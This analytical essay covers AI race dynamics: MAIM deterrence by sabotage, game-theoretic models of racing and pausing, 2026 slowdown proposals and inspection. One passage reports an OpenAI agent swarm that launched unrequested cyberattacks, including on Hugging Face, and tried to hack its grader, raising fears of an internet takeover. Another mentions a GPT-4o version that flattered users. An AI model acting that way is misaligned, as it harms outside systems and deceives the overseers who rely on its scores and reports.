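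Abecassis reaches the same conclusion without algebra. The expected gains from an AI project may seem so large that threatening to sabotage it is not enough to deter a state, and rivals would have to threaten broader attacks. Deterrence by denial would then become deterrence by punishment, which is usually less stable.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to threaten only the most dangerous kinds of research, such as a recursion, so that a country that avoids them can keep the rest of its AI industry. Suppose ordinary AI development is worth 200 to the country, and sabotage of its data centres would destroy that too. Racing is then worthwhile only if it beats 200 instead of nothing, which requires π to be above 21 per cent. Sabotage that works about four times in five would therefore be enough to deter it. The more a country already earns from AI, the more such a threat could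 deter it, provided its rival would leave the ordinary development alone.

They also say MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. But that would be a dangerous moment, since the other side would have proof of a hostile project and fewer ways to stop it.

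### Would it stay limited?

An attacker can't control how a state responds to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative policy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, harden those projects, and conceal their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements on red lines. The comment defending MAIM accepts that threatening all-out retaliation is a plausible way to subvert it.

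Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with near paranoia. They also doubted the threat of sabotage itself. Mazarr says neither side could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point to less escalatory actions, such as the spying and hacking that states already do to each other, and expect views of what is acceptable to change as governments grasp the stakes.

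Their position on attribution is harder to defend. They say MAIM does not require the victim to know who sabotaged the project, since the risk of sabotage discourages the project whoever is responsible. But they also say early sabotage can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. Anonymous sabotage may be safer for the attacker than open sabotage, but it communicates much less, because the victim can't act on a warning without knowing who sent it and what they object to. If a training run fails for no obvious reason, the laboratory may blame an engineering fault, a criminal gang or the wrong country. A forum post, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, warns that governments already use armed groups for attacks they can plausibly deny.

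### How likely is it?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough numbers for the prediction. He assumes the United States is ahead and breaks the argument into three steps, each depending on the ones before it.

1. China expects superintelligence in American hands alone to leave it almost powerless (70 per cent).
2. China then attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60 per cent).
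3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Together these give a chance of about one in four (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25). Each figure is a personal judgement. On the first step, Delaney thinks China would probably notice a fast American advance, but says many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Attacking would be a drastic break with existing norms, which makes the second step less likely. On the third, American voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, but a president might not want to look weak.

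On the same figures, China attacks and the United States does not back down in 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 17 per cent of cases, which is a worse outcome. The table shows how the outcomes change when one or two of the inputs change.

| Inputs (steps 1, 2, 3) | China attacks, US backs down | China attacks, US does not back down | No serious attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's: 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 25% | 17% | 58% |
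| China more fearful: 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 32% | 22% | 46% |
| China readier to attack: 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| US readier to back down: 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 | 34% | 8% | 58% |
| US promises to retaliate: 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 | 11% | 17% | 72% |

Raising any one input by 0.2 makes a slowdown more likely by a similar amount, but the third input, Washington's readiness to compromise, matters most for safety. Raising it halves the chance of an unresolved confrontation, while making China more fearful or more aggressive increases that chance. The last row assumes that an American promise to retaliate deters China from some attacks and also makes Washington less willing to retreat. Under those assumptions, the chance of a slowdown falls by more than half and the chance of an unresolved confrontation does not change.

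Delaney's definitions probably make the estimate too low in one respect. If Washington expected sabotage and so never raced, there would be no attack, and his second step would count as a failure even though MAIM had succeeded. He also leaves other countries out of the estimate, though he notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it has no hope of catching up. Russia also has little AI of its own to sabotage in return, so the threat between it and the United States would hardly be mutual.

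Whether MAIM would be good depends on what it would replace. Delaney compares a nuclear war that grows out of sabotage, a long joint slowdown, and an American race with no interference. If one in ten of the unresolved confrontations became a nuclear war, that would add 1.7 percentage points of risk. If a slowdown cut the chance of losing control of superintelligence from 20 to 10 per cent, that would remove 2.5 points at Delaney's odds. MAIM would then come out slightly ahead if the two disasters were equally bad, but a modest change in any of these guesses would reverse the answer.

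### What 2026 has changed

Faster progress has made both sabotage and mistakes more consequential. At the pace METR measured in November, a six-month delay would leave a laboratory's models able to complete tasks only about a third as long as they otherwise could. If a recursion cut the doubling time for task length to one month, an intelligence service that took three months to confirm its suspicions would find the rival's models completing tasks eight times as long as when it first suspected something.

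The proposed red line has also become less clear. Leading laboratories already leave most of their coding to AI, but people still direct the research. This falls between the AI-assisted research that Hendrycks and Khoja accept and the fully automated research they would have states deter. According to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September said the laboratories were racing toward a system that would keep improving itself without people. No government has publicly treated any of this as grounds for sabotage.

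If an attack destroyed half of America's computing power, American developers would still have about eight times as much as Chinese developers. An attacker could do more damage by targeting the few largest clusters, where laboratories train their best models, but laboratories are looking for ways to train across several sites. China's computing power is smaller and easier to cripple, but some Chinese companies have rented servers in countries such as Malaysia, and sabotaging those would mean attacking a third country.

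Export controls already let Washington slow Chinese AI without attacking anything. China could try something similar by restricting access to the critical raw materials it controls. These are the measures governments actually use, and they are much less escalatory than the ones the MAIM debate is mostly about.

Many Americans want to protect data centres rather than accept their vulnerability. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends that Congress create a federal framework because data centres have become more valuable targets for physical attack. It focuses on individuals or groups who get inside. Guards and fences would not stop a missile, so in principle a country could protect its data centres from terrorists and still leave them exposed to a rival state. But these precautions would also make covert sabotage harder.

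The hacking skills of recent models may have a similar effect, because an AI company can use a strong model to find and fix its own security flaws quickly, as Mozilla did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who prefer deterrence to racing, worry that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles. They think this would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

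Researchers at RAND see hardening as part of the solution. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would also disperse and defend its data centres, watch the other closely and avoid falling far behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would justify a war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly calls for an AI industry that can survive an attack, without any limit on how fast it advances.

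Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a race between heavily hardened AI projects would invite panic. This is the security dilemma again, because rivals can't tell whether a country has buried a data centre because it fears attack or because it is preparing to dominate. The ambiguity does little harm if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, since no single project could be decisive. But rivals would have good reason to fear the buried data centre if recursive AI improvement could produce a decisive lead within months.

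Governments have so far shown little sign of accepting MAIM. In early 2026, Mazarr found that neither the United States nor China was thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay ahead, and most Chinese experts did not see a moment of defeat approaching. Victor Gao's remark about AI dominance comes closest to a Chinese statement of MAIM's premise, but he is a commentator, and he offered it as a reason to build AI.

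The United States has openly sought dominance in AI, and no rival is publicly known to have threatened sabotage in response. An executive order from November 2025 compared the American AI effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, President Trump answered, "Whoever wins AI wins." The lack of public threats is some evidence against the theory that open bids for dominance provoke sabotage. It isn't conclusive, because sabotage could be kept secret, and rivals may reasonably wait until AI begins improving itself instead of reacting to a speech.

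The most promising change for MAIM's supporters came on 12 September 2026, the day before Trump's remark, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered independent auditors permanent access to the company's systems, comparable to that of its own employees, and asked competitors to do the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour. Auditors with that much access could probably tell whether a recursion had begun, which spies and satellites do badly. But Beijing would see the auditors' results only if the companies and Washington allowed it.

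## Does racing make a country safer, and can rivals agree to slow down?

Rivals could agree to build AI more slowly instead of threatening to sabotage each other's projects, as they would under MAIM. Advocates of racing usually reply that no government would keep such an agreement, because it would do better by cheating. That is true in a prisoner's dilemma, but it may be false if winning the race is itself dangerous.

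### What else follows from the case for racing

The case for racing to superintelligence assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect their survival. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both premises in *The Manhattan Trap*, and argue that anyone who believes them should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

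On these premises, as under MAIM, a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A country could race without much risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or expected to win. But rivals who did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so there would be no need to outrun them. Data centres on that scale are hard to hide. Rivals who expected to win would have to be close behind, which would leave the leader no time for caution.

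Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat the world's strongest armies could also defeat its owner's, though they take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. A decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress, because slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Fast progress leaves engineers little time to check that their methods of control still work. Even if those methods did work, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own courts and legislature as over foreign armies.

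This argument applies only to a race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say a country can seek a general lead in technology without one. Their argument also leaves a reason to race. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

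They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two figures, contradicting their text.) If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above 11 per cent. In the earlier version of this game, with less to gain from mutual restraint, the threshold was 80 per cent. How much trust an agreement needs depends on how bad governments think a race would be.

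Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would cause a war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they suggest that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack a rival's project but also careless about their own. A government that fears superintelligence enough to build it cautiously may also fear it enough to attack a rival's project.

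They also answer Aschenbrenner's claim that America could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to make its systems safe. That works only if Washington cares about safety, and they find little sign that the Trump administration does. They recommend sharing safety research even without a treaty, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison isn't perfect, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to a rival's army.

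### Would it be safer to get there faster?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in her chapter of a collection written with colleagues, that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments suspect that a rival is close but cannot be sure. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty about Soviet and American intentions contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten this period. Once AGI exists, it could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction.

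If each year of uncertainty carries a 1 per cent chance of war, twenty such years carry an 18 per cent chance and five carry 5 per cent. Kreps expects AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so moving faster could prevent a lot of harm.

In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicts that computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the uncertain period is already short. Cutting it from two years to 18 months would lower the chance of war by only about half a percentage point, and rushing could easily add more risk than that.

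Brundage offers evidence that AI companies already rush. They used to wait many months before releasing some models, but by 2025 they described outside tests lasting days or weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems escalate a clash before people can stop it.

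Kreps assumes that governments can see their rivals' test results and the scale of their training. A race gives each side a reason to hide both, and she concedes that an open state may lose out to a secretive rival. Her own historical example also suggests that uncertainty continues after a weapon arrives. Both superpowers had hydrogen bombs by the mid-1950s, yet the Cuban missile crisis came in 1962. Her case for openness is stronger than her case for speed, because governments that can see each other's progress are less likely to misjudge it, however fast they move.

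### When a selfish state would pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when a purely self-interested state would accept a moratorium. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each decide once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses can still build superintelligence, but more slowly and with no risk of losing control of it. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

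Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a cost C. When the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice if

C > W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × λ − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and λ is the state's chance of losing if both pause. B measures the boost from cutting corners. It equals (1 − s) / σ, where σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

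If two states are evenly matched (λ = 0.5), with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, then B is 1.5. Pausing is better when C is above about 1.6, meaning the catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The table gives our payoffs when C is 3.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We pause** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **We race** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

If the rival state pauses, racing raises our chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. But because we might lose control, winning is worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40, so the expected value of racing is 0.82 × 0.40 = 0.33. Pausing is better if we think the rival is at least 48 per cent likely to pause too. If C, the harm from losing control, were 1 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

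The next table shows how uncertainty and the winner's advantage affect the values of C at which the best choice changes. The states are still evenly matched.

| | Race whatever the rival does | Do what the rival does | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Half the winner's advantage (W = 0.5) | C below 0.3 | 0.3 to 3.9 | above 3.9 |
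| Twice the uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

A smaller prize makes pausing attractive sooner, and so does uncertainty, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins.

A lead also changes each side's best choice. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause, it will pause even against a racing rival once C is above 1.4. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.6, so between those values the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it. Above 3.6 the leader still pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard's best response is to pause too. This gives some support to the view that a clear lead makes caution possible, provided the leader really fears a catastrophe.

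The model assumes that a pause removes all the risk, which favours a moratorium. On the other hand, it leaves out the danger of war that worries Katzke and Futerman. Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain.

In practice, C is whatever leaders believe it to be. Roussel and colleagues think C is rising, and cite polls, a 2023 statement by leading researchers and the creation of government AI safety institutes. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. The warning in *Qiushi* about an intelligence explosion suggests that concern in Beijing has grown more recently, though an essay in a Party journal may not reflect how Xi Jinping weighs the risk.

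### What caution costs the leader

Ordinary safety rules cost the leader much less than a pause would. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander looks at state bills that require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help people cause mass casualties. He estimates that testing would cost about $25 million and that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise the total cost of the rules to about 1 per cent of training costs. He allows another 1 per cent for stricter rules later.

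He assumes that America has ten times as much computing power as China. Safety rules would then reduce the largest model it could train from ten times the size of China's best to about 9.8 times. He equates the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, the rules shorten it by three to six days. He cites an estimate that selling China advanced chips could cut the American computing advantage much further, to about two to one.

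Alexander also thinks some safety rules could lengthen the lead. California's law SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, which should help against Chinese spies. He worries more about rules such as Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, which burden the schools, hospitals and small firms that use AI, because he expects China to compete hardest on adoption.

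His estimate does not cover a deliberate slowdown, in which a country mainly loses time. Suppose American laboratories work at half speed while Chinese ones continue at full speed. A lead of 6.5 months then lasts 13 months, in which the Americans make 6.5 months of progress. They gain 6.5 extra months for safety work before China catches up, and they would gain the same at any other reduced speed. The lead therefore limits how much time one country can gain by slowing down alone. In practice it might gain somewhat more, since Chinese developers that distil American models would have less to learn from.

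### Reassuring a rival

A leader that doesn't want to slow down could instead try to convince its rivals that it won't use its lead to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. As with the deal Aschenbrenner imagined, nobody could hold a dominant country to its promise, and its leaders' intentions might change once they had that power.

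A government can't prove its good faith by spending money. One that planned to crush its rivals would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack now, so it would pay too. A penalty for breaking its promise works better, but the penalty has to be larger than the gain from breaking the promise. Damage to the government's reputation probably isn't a large enough penalty, and American voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary.

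Patell and Guest suggest combining several weak measures. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. The Pentagon could tell Congress more about secret AI weapons, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike. The wording of such a law would matter because an AI-enabled strike might last much less than a week. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week.

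Their bolder ideas are more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could destroy them if America attacked a rival. It could also build weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept anything like this today, and an aggressive America with powerful AI might seize the chips back.

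Partial reassurance may still be enough to prevent an attack, because a rival doesn't know that an AI lead would be decisive. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that America will get it, and a 50 per cent chance that America would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The overall risk of destruction is 15 per cent. If a preventive war would do China a tenth of the harm that destruction would, China attacks. If American reassurance halves the chance China gives to America using its advantage this way, the overall risk falls to 7.5 per cent and China holds back. Open talk of American dominance raises China's estimate of that chance.

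### The attempts to slow down in 2026

Until 2026 the main calls for a slowdown came from outside the leading companies. In July of that year, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. They said their companies were close to fully automating AI research.

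In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind. The first was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including one on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system grading their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show how dangerous ones might behave, but he argues that an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the risk.

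He proposes three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, joint standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also repeats Anthropic's calls for chip controls and an end to Chinese distillation. He wants one or two years, but America is six or seven months ahead, so he needs either a longer lead or China's cooperation.

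Restricting China's access to chips makes it less likely to cooperate. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says Xi Jinping called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook". The state-run Global Times said the plan was meant to curb Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". China's complaint is partly fair, because a limit on everyone's speed would keep the leader ahead, and Amodei himself says that pacing need not sacrifice America's lead.

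In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a similar objection about companies. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and asks why the industry should regulate itself. Independent evaluation would partly address his objection, since evaluators could check Anthropic as well as its competitors, but it would not settle who should decide how fast AI development goes.

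Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites a Reuters report that he stressed the importance of keeping America's lead over China. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for industry-wide steps similar to the evaluators he had proposed. In this November essay, he asks Congress for laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and pacing, and for speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

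On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit, The Next Web reported. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Unlike a limit on speed, a limit on ability lets followers catch up. Suppose the leader's models are four times as capable as the follower's and both double in capability every year. If a speed limit makes both double every two years instead, the leader's models remain four times as capable. If the leader has to stop at its current level, the follower catches up in two years. Beijing would therefore probably find a limit on ability easier to accept, while Washington may object to it for the same reason.

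OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model gives the next three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 1/0.25, or 4. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. This can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text.

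Governments have so far agreed on less than the companies have proposed. During Xi's state visit in September, Washington announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on how capable its models may become or how fast they improve.

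### What inspectors could check

In the trust dilemma, inspections would only need to make each side fairly confident that the other was keeping an agreement. Inspection tools differ a great deal in what they can establish.

| Question | What an outsider can learn today |
|---|---|
| Where are the largest data centres? | A good deal, from satellite images, construction and electricity use |
| Who controls the chips? | Often unclear, because companies rent servers abroad |
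| What are the chips computing? | Very little without access to the site or its software |
| How efficient are the algorithms? | Very little |
| What can a released model do? | A good deal, from testing it |
| Is there a secret model? | Almost nothing certain |

Brundage thinks computing power is a promising place to start, partly because only a few companies make the best chips. But he doubts that visible signs alone will show whether a data centre is doing military or civilian work. He hopes special hardware could eventually report what a chip has computed without revealing commercial secrets. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one version of this technology might need several more years of development.

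Limits on computing power also weaken over time as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed to train an equally good model fell by two-thirds each year, after two years a permitted data centre could train a model that would once have required nine times as many chips. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that such efficiency gains would make superintelligence harder to control, as would spreading a training run across many sites.

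Katzke and Futerman base their hopes for a treaty on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's research on arms control. Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that AI in general meets neither condition but that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need unusually large data centres and would not yet be part of the economy.

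Vaynman and Volpe say AI falls in an arms control "dead zone", where checks thorough enough to work would expose military and economic secrets. The evidence in 2026 favours their view. Companies use the same data centres and much the same models to serve customers and to develop the next generation of models, so inspectors could not easily examine a superintelligence project on its own. Vaynman and Volpe suggest instead that leading states and companies form a cartel and require military AI to be recognisable, for example through verifiable watermarks or separate hardware.

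Amodei compares evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. These evaluators can check only companies that let them in, and a government that wanted to cheat could run a project elsewhere. It is also hard to prove that a known model is harmless, because anyone who has its parameters can cheaply remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* and IFP both call for America and China to prepare ways to verify an agreement. If the two countries wait until they want a treaty, they may not have time to build the tools.

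Some agreements need much less verification. Brundage suggests that the United States and China agree on human oversight of AI and on security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the best models, because each country benefits when the other does both well. They could also warn each other of serious accidents. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, but the United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents before any such crisis.
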